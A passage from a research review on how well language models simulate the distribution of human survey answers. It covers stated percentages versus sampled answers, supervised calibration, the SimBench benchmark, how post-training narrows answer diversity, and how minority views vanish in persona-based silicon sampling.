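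The success of the list shows that it is another form of description. Across ten lists for each target, the answers came in almost the same order, which would not happen if the model were drawing them at random. For a fair coin, GPT-4o alternated heads and tails. A model writing a list can check the answers already in it and add whichever is missing, but in separate calls it cannot see its earlier answers. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one answer, the failure returned.

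GPT-4's 21% knowledge-to-simulation gap therefore probably reflects a difference between two kinds of description, and so understates how badly the model would do if a researcher asked for one answer at a time, as most simulations do. Chance is also a less plausible explanation for the gap, because a model that deliberately composes a list of 30 answers can get within about 0.03 of any distribution over four options, much closer than the 0.115 expected from random draws.

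Post-training seems to make the problem worse. For the open model OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from the stated targets was 0.236 for the base model and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 after three successive stages of post-training. Further training on code, without instructions, did not have this effect on a Qwen model. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewards for single answers make post-trained models worse at this, because a model that always repeats the best answer gets the highest reward. The base models were not reliable samplers either, and these comparisons cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

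Newer and larger models still have the problem, though to different degrees. When asked for one answer at a time, GPT-5.4 had an average distance of 0.29 from the five targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.47, and GPT-4o had 0.52. When asked for lists of 20, neither newer model was ever more than 0.05 from the target.

On real survey questions, the model also has to estimate what people think. On 100 OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated percentages were 0.22 from the public's answers, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated people were 0.46 away. The stated percentages were still closer on the 25 questions where they were least accurate, at 0.34 compared with 0.49, so their advantage wasn't limited to questions the model was well informed about.

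### Does the advantage of stated percentages hold elsewhere?

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods so far, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open models to questions from four US and German surveys. Of the eight methods it tested, three read the model's probability for each option, three forced the model to reply in a fixed format, and two let the model write freely and then had it sort its own text into one of the options. The models played individual respondents, and the researchers then combined the answers into groups.

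Stated percentages reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 and 0.30 on two German election surveys, compared with the usual reading of option probabilities. On a US election survey the reduction was only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Stated percentages had the best overall result for groups, but letting the model write freely before stating percentages did slightly better on the 2025 German election. Having a model reason before it answered did not consistently help.

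Option probabilities were also unstable. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and replaced their text with letters, neither of which should affect an opinion. Among the larger models, agreement between a simulated person's answers under these changes was 0.27 for option probabilities and 0.60 for stated percentages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the same advantage in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model a person's demographic details and asked for either one answer or a probability for every option. On ten questions from the US General Social Survey, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the public's answers was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 when they gave probabilities.

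The better match for the whole population did not extend to differences between groups. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political leaning explains. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but as much as 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Asking Sonnet 4.6 for probabilities made such exaggeration slightly worse on the US survey. A model can therefore reproduce the national split in opinion almost exactly while assigning the dissenting views to the wrong people.

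The best method depends on the kind of model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that stated percentages were more accurate than repeated answers for most general-purpose models, but that repeated answers tended to be more accurate for models trained on data about human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second with repeated answers and last with stated percentages.

### Correcting the distribution with human data

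If a model's errors follow a pattern, some real survey answers may be enough to correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, with a method called supervised calibration. In their example, which asks how much people trust doctors and nurses, the model's distribution over the four answers is 60/20/20/0, while people's is 25/50/10/15. Each answer gives a pair of model share and human share: (0.60, 0.25), (0.20, 0.50), (0.20, 0.10) and (0, 0.15). A regression fitted to many such pairs predicts the human share from the model's share. To correct a new distribution, the method applies the regression to each share and rescales the results to add up to 1.

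Kambhatla and colleagues tested 15 models on questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a survey on trust in science. They used OpinionQA's alignment score, multiplied by 100 so a perfect match scores 100. Calibration raised the score in 95% of settings, by 16.3 points on average. The averages for the five main models, with no group named in the prompt, were as follows.

| Method | Before calibration | After calibration |
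|---|---|---|
| Five answers to reworded prompts | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Five answers to the same prompt | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Verbalized distribution | 80.1 | 85.1 |

After calibration, the choice of method hardly mattered. As few as one to ten human distributions were often enough to fit the regression, so the correction would need very little human data.

Part of this result may come from calibration discarding the models' information. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method ended with exactly the same score, 80.3, which would be unlikely unless the regression was returning much the same distribution whatever the model's output. A flat distribution approximates human answers well when they are spread fairly evenly, so discarding the model's output can raise the score. The scores also depend on only about nine questions, because Kambhatla and colleagues held out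 a tenth of their 92.

The correction is also limited because the regression adjusts each share separately. If a model gives two answers 20% each, they stay equal after calibration, even if 50% of people chose one and 10% the other. The method can spread out a distribution that is too concentrated, but it cannot reliably repair one like 30/60/10, where the model has swapped the shares of the two larger groups of residents. Not every group benefited. With stated percentages, calibration raised the average score for Central Africa from 69.7 to 81.1 but lowered the score for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6.

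Arabi and colleagues address the other half of the problem and train a model to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. The model answers the same prompt many times, and each answer $x_i$ earns the reward

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the share that the answer should have and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the model's other answers. Suppose the target is the residents' 60/30/10 and 90% of the other answers favour broad expansion. One more answer of that kind earns 2(0.6 − 0.9) = −0.6. An answer in favour of keeping current car access, which none of the others gave, earns 2(0.1 − 0) = 0.2. The reward thus encourages a minority answer only as long as it is too rare.

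After this training, the small Qwen model's probability of heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct rate. On kinds of distribution not included in the training, its typical distance was 0.38 above a perfect sampler's. The training also cannot correct the target itself, so if a model's estimate for a group is wrong, its samples would only match that wrong estimate more closely.

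### Reading a published distance

A published distance depends on the method as well as the model, and changing the method can reverse a ranking. In Meister and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 is closer to people than GPT-4 when the researcher reads option probabilities (0.455 against 0.550), but GPT-4 is closer when both models state percentages (0.229 against 0.291). Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about which model is better by comparing a distance based on stated percentages in one paper with a distance based on option probabilities in another.

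The right method depends on the use. Someone who wants to estimate a poll's result should ask for percentages. Someone who wants to know what users will see should look at the answers the model gives, because a model that correctly states that 10% of residents want to keep car access may never argue for that view itself. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured how often a model's stated percentages and its own answers differ. They asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest option probability, which is the answer the model gives when it always picks its most likely reply. The two methods were about equally good at identifying people's most common answer, so the advantage of the stated percentages came from their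 more realistic spread.

A realistic spread can also produce a good score by accident. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B for percentages without naming a country, then compared them with the answers of people in 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were close to evenly divided and the model's percentages were fairly flat, so the two would match well even if the model had learned nothing about Mongolia. Comparing each score with that of a uniform guess on the same questions reveals such cases, as it does for GPT-4 and the books.

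Few-shot examples, temperature scaling and calibration all use real survey answers, so scores obtained with them do not show how well a model would match a group that nobody has surveyed.

Researchers who need individual answers can have the model state percentages, then use a random-number generator to draw answers from them, as Meister and colleagues suggest. This restores minority answers at the stated rate. But if the program draws the answer to each question separately, it loses the connections between one person's opinions. A simulated resident's view on car-free streets would then be unrelated to their view on parking charges.

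## SimBench: how post-training changes the match with human disagreement

The tests described so far used different questions, prompts and distance measures, and most relied on opinion surveys. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SIMBENCH*, converted 20 existing datasets to one format and gave the same test to 45 models. They also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, so their results show on which questions post-training brings a model closer to people and on which it moves the model farther away.

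### Twenty datasets and one score

Hu and colleagues looked for datasets with many participants and with multiple-choice or rating questions that a person can answer in one step. In some, people state opinions or describe their own character. In others, they choose between gambles, respond to moral dilemmas, rate jokes or answer factual questions. The participants come from more than 130 countries, but only eight of the datasets have representative samples, and all the questions are in English.

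One part of the benchmark, SimBenchPop, has 7,167 test cases, each pairing a question with everyone who answered it. The prompt briefly describes these people, for example as US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The other part, SimBenchGrouped, has 6,343 test cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. Hu and colleagues drew these cases from five large surveys with at least 300 people in each group, and picked questions on which the groups differed strongly. Post-trained models write out their predicted distribution of answers, while for base models the program reads the probabilities of the answer options.

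In the first version of the paper, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) calculated the score for each question as

$$S(P,Q)=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the people's answer distribution, $Q$ is the model's and $U$ is a uniform guess. If the uniform guess is at a total variation distance of 0.30 from people and the model is at 0.18, the model has removed 40% of the guess's error and scores 40. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does worse than the uniform guess scores below zero. The formula fails when people split evenly, because the uniform guess is then exactly right and the denominator is zero. The final version therefore divides by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset.

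Like total variation distance, the SimBench score can fail to show that a model has dropped an answer given by a minority of people. On the question about car-free streets, a model that answers 50/50/0 scores 25 by the per-question formula, while one that answers 90/10/0 scores −12.5. SimBench also has no human baseline. With 300 respondents spread evenly over four options, sampling noise alone produces a total variation distance of about 0.04, so even a perfect model would score nearer 90 than 100 on the smallest survey groups.

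### Which models and tasks did well

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 at about 34.5. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, and ten of those scored below zero. The score does not measure how far a model's predictions are from a uniform distribution, so it cannot support Hu and colleagues' claim that the best model's predictions are closer to uniform than to people's answers.

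The newest models in the ranking date from spring 2025, so 40.8 is not a limit on current models. Evidence on newer models comes from other tests. The percentages that Claude Opus 4.6 stated in the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues would score about 48, but opinion surveys are among the easier parts of SimBench, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored 67 on OpinionQA. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a benchmark of attitudes and behaviour in online security, found little progress between generations, with versions of GPT-5 averaging 59.9 on its quality score and versions of GPT-4.1 averaging 57.0.

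Larger models did better on SimBench. Llama 3.1's post-trained versions scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. This may not hold for every kind of simulation, since OpenAI's smaller models beat its larger ones on the security benchmark. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference, raising o4-mini's SimBench score by 1.2 points and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.3. An updated version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) also reports that reasoning effort did not change Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at simulating interviewed people.

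Hu and colleagues compared the SimBench scores of eight of the models with their results on other benchmarks. The scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.71 with Chatbot Arena ratings. This fits the idea that simulating a population depends more on knowing about people than on pleasing them. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.69 to 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.94 by the usual approximation, so the correlation with MMLU-Pro may be higher only by chance.

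Scores varied more between tasks than between the leading models. The table gives the range for the five best models on some of the datasets.

| Task | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|
| Judging the safety of chatbot conversations | 75 to 80 |
| US opinion polls (OpinionQA) | 59 to 67 |
| Classic moral dilemmas | 44 to 71 |
| Conspiracy beliefs | 16 to 33 |
| Choices between gambles | −18 to 16 |
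| Rating jokes | −25 to −8 |
| Machiavellianism questionnaire | −33 to −9 |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | −57 to −11 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that models predict what people say better than what they choose, and that post-training makes it harder for a model to simulate attitudes its developers discourage. The models' good results on the classic dilemmas count against the first suggestion. Results on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others, fit the second, but results on jokes do not fit it well. Hu and colleagues also write that results on conspiracy beliefs are often worse than a uniform guess, but their plotted scores for the five best models are low, not negative.

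The five models also lost accuracy when they simulated a particular group instead of the general population on the same question. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 5.0 for political groups and 4.8 for members of particular religions, compared with 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for men and women. These losses are probably an upper bound, because Hu and colleagues chose questions that divide the groups. A loss could mean that a model ignored the group's description or that it exaggerated how much the group differs from everyone else.

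### Post-training helps with consensus and hurts with disagreement

Hu and colleagues measured how much people disagreed on each question using normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of options. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. The residents' 60/30/10 split has a normalized entropy of 0.82, and a 76/24 split on a yes-no question has one of 0.80.

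SimBench sorted the questions into bins by the normalized entropy of the human answers and calculated how many points the 13 post-trained models gained over their base models in each bin. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and at a normalized entropy of about 0.8 it turned into a loss. The correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.94.

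That correlation is between averages over many questions, which hide most of the variation, so it is a weak guide to any single question. In a regression on 207,837 individual results, the dataset, the model and the entropy of the human answers together explained only 17% of the variation in distance. But the directions were clear, with the predicted distance falling by 0.25 for base models and rising by 0.10 for post-trained ones as people went from full agreement to an even split.

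Part of this pattern would appear even if base models had no information about how opinions divide. Suppose a flat model answers every yes-no question 50/50, while a concentrated model always gives 100% to the majority's answer. The flat model is at a distance of 0.5 from people who all agree and 0 from people who split evenly, and the concentrated model's distances are the reverse. The two models are equally far from people who split 75 to 25, which is a normalized entropy of 0.81. If the people outside the majority spread evenly over the other answers, this turning point is at 0.79 with three options and 0.77 with four. Hu and colleagues found their turning point at almost the same entropy.

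Real models are less extreme than these two. The best base models beat the uniform guess, although the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored only 1.2 overall, which is hardly better. The SimBench results are good evidence that post-training makes a model's predictions more concentrated, but weaker evidence that base models can predict which minority views exist and how common they are.

### The proposed mechanism

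Hu and colleagues explain the loss by what each stage of training optimizes. Training on text minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, where $p$ is the distribution in the data and $q$ is the model's. This objective is called mass-covering because the divergence is large when the model gives little probability to anything that occurs often in the data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback minimizes the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the distribution that the reward favours. This objective is called mode-seeking because the divergence depends mainly on the outputs the model produces and increases little when the model leaves others out.

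Suppose 49% of residents want to expand car-free streets, 49% want to keep current car access and 2% want a compromise with exemptions. A model that cannot match this split has to produce either a flat distribution or one that favors one side.

| Model's answers (expand/exempt/keep) | KL(people‖model) | KL(model‖people) |
|---|---|---|
| 33/33/33 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 96/2/2 | 1.79 | 0.84 |

The mass-covering measure (in bits) gives a better score to the flat distribution, even though a third of that distribution's answers are for a compromise that hardly anyone wants. The mode-seeking measure gives a better score to the model that chooses one side's answer and almost never the other's.

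The choice between the two divergences matters only when a model cannot match its target exactly. If it can, both divergences are zero at the match, and both kinds of training should lead to the same result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight very simple models that could not match their target. Trained to produce valid outputs with only a weak penalty for changing, they became 99.6% valid but ended at an average total variation distance of 0.70 from the target. The same kind of model could have reached 0.36.

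The reward can also remove disagreement from the target itself. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible result of training with a reward $r$ and a penalty $\tau$ for moving away from the starting model $q_0$:

$$q^*(a)=\frac{q_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b q_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the starting model matches the residents' 60/30/10 and broad expansion earns one point more reward than the other answers. A $\tau$ of 1 then gives 80/15/5, a $\tau$ of 0.5 gives 92/6/2, and a $\tau$ of 0.25 gives about 98.8/0.9/0.3. The paper presents the formula as a guarantee against collapse, since no answer falls to zero. But at a $\tau$ of 0.25, a view that one resident in ten holds would appear in only about one answer in 300, even if the training worked perfectly.

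### How far the data support the mechanism

Hu and colleagues tested their explanation with a mediation analysis, which splits post-training's effect on the score into the part that comes from changes in entropy and the rest. One regression estimates how much post-training changes the normalized entropy of a model's predictions. Another estimates how the score depends on that entropy and on post-training. Both control for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of the people's answers.

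Post-training lowered the entropy of the predictions by 0.11, and each additional unit of entropy raised the score by 15.6 points. The indirect effect of post-training, through lower entropy, was therefore −1.74 points (calculated from unrounded figures). The direct effect was +6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following, so the total effect was +4.72 points. This explains how post-trained models can have the best overall scores even though they do worse on divisive questions.

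The paper's main finding is that more entropy in the predictions helps on questions where people disagree and hurts where they agree, but this analysis assumes it is equally useful on every question. The −1.74 is an average over both kinds of question, so it probably understates the damage on divisive ones. The regressions also cannot show why entropy fell. A mode-seeking objective would lower it, but so would any other change that concentrated the predictions.

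A larger problem is that base models were scored on option probabilities and post-trained models on stated percentages, so the 6.46 points include the effect of changing methods. Hu and colleagues had a good reason for this choice, because post-trained models scored far lower on option probabilities, in many cases well below zero. But the proposed mechanism is about how often a model gives each answer, and a model can state a realistic spread of percentages even if its own answers never vary.

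The mechanism also concerns reinforcement learning, while Hu and colleagues count any alignment-related training as post-training. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses often comes first, and its objective is mass-covering, like that of ordinary training on text, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 13.8 as a base model to −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning, although this stage should do little harm if the objective alone explains the effect. The switch to stated percentages may account for part of the drop. The next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It raised the 13-billion version's score to 9.4 but lowered the 7-billion version's score further.

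In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) avoided this problem by measuring the replies themselves. They had 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reply to each prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the later stages each changed it by four points. In the general assistant version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23 points. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

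Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the training data. Two other models had written all the examples for the reasoning version, while the assistant's examples came from a wider range of sources. A mass-covering objective can only cover what is in the data, and data written by two similar models would have little variety. This is evidence against blaming the loss of diversity on reinforcement learning alone, but RLHF could still be partly responsible. The versions that kept 93% were rewarded for things such as correct mathematics and working code, where one answer need not be more popular than another. The study also compares the models' answers with one another rather than with people's, and it would miss diversity that had moved inside single answers.

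Further training doesn't have to favour consensus. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for Meta's post-trained version. Unlike Meta's version, Centaur did better on questions where people disagreed than on those where they agreed. The behaviour a model learns to imitate seems to matter at least as much as the direction of the divergence.

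### Base and post-trained models under the same test

Grief-Albert and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the same two tasks, so the method did not change between them. In the simulated interviews described earlier, the base models were closer to people. When both had to state percentages, the post-trained version was closer in two of the three pairs. Olmo 3 32B improved from 0.223 to 0.185 (lower is closer) and Qwen3 14B from 0.236 to 0.213, while the smallest Olmo model got slightly worse, from 0.278 to 0.285.

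With the method held constant, post-training mostly improved the models' estimates of opinion but made their own answers less varied. Simulated interviews from post-trained models were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as those from base models, even at a sampling temperature of 1.5. Base models also better reproduced which groups resemble each other. Their rank correlation with the real pattern was 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models.

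Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training gives a model one dominant character, a helpful assistant, and that the people it simulates sound alike because that assistant is playing all of them. They acknowledge that a simple loss of entropy would also explain the results. They did not separate divisive questions from the rest, so they did not test SimBench's turning point. Outside researchers cannot check whether the pattern holds for the strongest models, because the companies that build them do not release the base versions.

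### Survey fine-tuning and the loss of spread within countries

A natural remedy would be to train models on real survey answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried this with World Values Survey data from 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion, trust in others and general values, and the model predicted that person's answer to one of six questions left out of training. Ziaei measured accuracy and the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the predicted answers divided by that of the real answers, averaged over countries and questions.

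Ziaei followed one model, Llama 3.1 70B, through the stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training process. The survey training then started from the DPO version and used DPO again. The five Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
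| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO, then survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Half of the spread in the model's answers disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, again the stage with the mass-covering objective, while accuracy hardly changed. The base model's answers varied more than people's, and its average error was larger than the later versions', so its wide spread was partly noise. Training on survey answers raised accuracy by 8.2 points and moved the model's distributions closer to the human ones (the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55), but reduced the spread further.

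Accuracy and spread conflict because people with the same description can give different answers. If 60% of residents with the same description want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 10% want to keep car access, a model that predicts broad expansion for all of them is right 60% of the time, while one that draws its predictions at random in the true proportions is right 46% of the time. Training for accuracy on individuals therefore rewards a model for leaving out minority answers when it cannot tell who holds them. Always giving each country's most common answer would have scored 63.2% on Ziaei's questions, better than any of the models, with no spread within countries.

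This doesn't explain the whole loss. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor using the information in the descriptions would have a spread ratio of about 0.31 on average. The survey-trained model's ratio was 0.25 for Kenya, 0.16 for Ethiopia and 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western countries. So for some countries the model also lost variation that could have been predicted from the descriptions. Ziaei thinks it plausible that the training data contain less text from these countries but did not measure this. The Qwen 3.5 9B models had at most a small gap between the two groups of countries, so the loss varies by model.

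A model's predictions can also miss differences between countries. One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 for "never" to 10 for "always". The survey-trained model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where it was asked, although Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44. GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. Most people would want an assistant to answer 1, but a researcher using the model to study attitudes to domestic violence would conclude that no one finds it acceptable.

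Several simple remedies did little to restore the spread. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the survey-trained model's predictions and raised its spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei also trained Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward equal to the share of people in the country who gave the predicted answer. A model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer, and the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. The reward that Arabi and colleagues used for the biased coin does not have this flaw. Replacing 5% of the survey-trained model's predictions with those of an untuned Qwen model raised the overall ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 in a held-out test, but Nigeria's ratio reached only 0.36, up from 0.13.

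Training on survey data doesn't always reduce the spread of a model's answers, however. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the average variance of a model's answers to 22 questions rose from 0.06 to 0.09 after fine-tuning on earlier survey data, close to the 0.10 among real respondents. The fine-tuned models' full answer distributions still differed significantly from people's on nearly every question. In Ziaei's experiments with Qwen, supervised fine-tuning on the survey lowered the spread ratio by 0.05 and DPO lowered it by 0.11, so part of the loss of spread depends on the training method. Ziaei's results come from only six questions, and respondents barely disagreed on one of them.

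## Surveys of simulated individuals: how minority answers disappear

Researchers who simulate surveys often want whole respondents, each with a full set of answers, rather than percentages for one question at a time. Pollsters are interested too, because real respondents have become hard to reach. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, published by the survey company Verasight, estimates that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. It adds that Gallup and other firms have begun researching simulated respondents.

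Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, called the basic method silicon sampling. It has four steps.

1. The researcher takes a list of people, usually from a real survey, with traits such as age, race, education and party.
2. A program turns each person's traits into a persona prompt. Argyle and colleagues wrote short backstories in the first person, while later studies often use a form such as "You are a 45-year-old White man".
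3. The model reads the persona prompt and a survey question and returns one answer.
4. The program adds up the answers, as a pollster would with real ones.

Because the researcher chooses whom to simulate, the sample can include the right share of older people, for example, even if they wrote little of the training text. Argyle and colleagues tested the method on US politics with GPT-3. They argued that a language model contains many biases rather than one, so describing a person can bring out the attitudes of similar people.

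*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) raises a doubt about that explanation. It compared many ways of setting up a simulation by how well each reproduced the correlations in human data. Among the set-ups that most often reproduced them better than a second half of the human sample, most used little or no demographic information.

Other early objections concerned the spread of the answers. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT personas rate their feelings toward 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a large US election survey, but the answers varied too little and changed with the wording and date of the prompt. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson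 (2025) ran studies with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups and found that four models misrepresented these groups and portrayed their members as too alike. Studies from 2026 show that these problems remain in newer models and help explain why.

### From 70/30 to 100/0

Suppose 100 personas share a profile, and real people with that profile split 70/30 between answers A and B. Suppose also that the model correctly gives A a probability of 0.7 for each persona. If the program records only the most likely answer for each persona, the survey result is 100/0.

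Adding more personas would not help, since 10,000 of them would also all answer A. An answer is counted only if it is the most likely one for at least one persona, so a view held by a tenth of every group disappears. If 60 personas lean 70/30 towards A and 40 lean 70/30 towards B, the total is 60/40 instead of the correct 54/46. Drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities would solve the problem if those probabilities were right, but post-trained models often put nearly all the probability on one option.

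Questions without a dominant answer are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that in 56.8% of question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, the most popular answer received at most 60% of responses.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using personas to answer OpinionQA questions. In one, each persona picked a single answer and the program counted the picks. In the other, each persona gave a percentage for every answer and the program averaged the percentages. With both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, the averaged percentages were consistently closer to people's answers. Increasing the number of personas from 30 to 100 made little difference.

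To find out why, Lee and colleagues calculated the entropy of the counted answers and, for each of 964 questions, the number of options that no persona chose. The personas often picked the same option, so the distribution had low entropy and many options got no votes. This matches the 70/30 example, because Lee and colleagues ran their simulations at a temperature of zero, where a model returns its most likely answer. But each persona in this test was built from only one trait, such as being female, which gave the model little basis for varying its answers. With more detailed personas, fewer options might have gone unchosen.

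Minority answers also disappear when the personas are detailed. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) built 640 South Korean personas, each with a life story as well as demographic traits. One survey question asked for the two best of nine ways to solve environmental problems. The 3,008 human respondents chose all 36 possible pairs, while personas played by GPT-6-sol chose 19 and those played by GPT-4.1-mini chose 11.

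People would produce more pairs than personas partly because there were more people. A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring how often two respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair. Across three questions of this kind, two people chose the same pair 4% to 8% of the time, and two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time.

Simulations can also underrepresent people who have no firm view. Huang and Lee's *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* compares three models' predictions with the answers of 340 Americans. When asked whether vaccines are safe, 26% of the people neither agreed nor disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted this answer for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, however, the models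 overpredicted the middle category, putting 56% to 86% of respondents there, compared with the 38% who chose it. Huang and Lee suggest that "neither agree nor disagree" often means having no opinion, while a model infers an opinion from the profile.

### Why predicting individuals conflicts with matching a population

Researchers can use a simulation to predict each person's answer or to reproduce the distribution of answers, and a change that helps with one may not help with the other. Huang and Lee tested this with six versions of the prompt that differed in where they mentioned the person's party and whether they addressed the model casually or presented a formal survey record.

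The formal record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals on the oversight question. Its weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger errors more, rose by 0.046 when averaged over the different positions of party in the prompt. But the distribution of its answers also moved further from the people's distribution, with the Wasserstein distance rising by 0.036 from about 0.37.

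This was an exception, since distributional fit clearly improved in 15 of 24 comparisons and clearly deteriorated in only two, both for Claude on this question. Claude's kappa rose only because its predictions had become more spread out, and its mean squared error also rose slightly, so the gain in kappa was not a clear gain in accuracy. The study therefore shows that kappa can rise while distributional fit worsens, but not that this usually happens.

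They can conflict for the reason that Ziaei's survey-trained model illustrated: people with the same description disagree, so the safest guess for each of them is the most common answer. For answers on a numerical scale, the same conflict follows from a standard identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

The total variance of people's answers $Y$ is the variance between the average answers for different profiles $X$ plus the average variance among people with the same profile. Predicting each profile's average answer minimizes the expected squared error, so a model that predicts individuals as well as possible by this measure leaves out all the disagreement among people with the same profile.

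Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how large that disagreement is. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each of 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. The profiles explained only 19% of the variance in people's answers, so ideal predictions from them would have had about a fifth of that variance.

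The models gave something like the typical answer for a profile. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average for the profile, while real people's answers correlated with it at 0.44. The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular person.

The models also exaggerated how much profiles differ. The variance between profiles was 3.2 times as large in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as large in GPT-5-mini's. The published figures imply that Gemini's answers had roughly 90% of the human variance overall. Someone comparing only the total variance would therefore see little wrong, even though exaggerated differences between profiles had replaced most of the disagreement among people with the same profile. Asking the model again did not restore that disagreement, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the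 variation among people with the same profile.

The conflict between the two aims does not account for all of the models' errors. Huang and Lee fitted an ordinary statistical model to human answers, using the same six traits the language models received. For people whose answers were not used in the fitting, its predictions had 71% and 83% of the human variance on the two questions, while GPT-5.4-mini's had about 25% on both. The statistical model's totals were also closer to people's than any language model's, although the difference from Gemini 3 Flash on the oversight question was within sampling error. The statistical model had the advantage of being fitted to other respondents' answers to the same question.

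### Opinions that fit together too well

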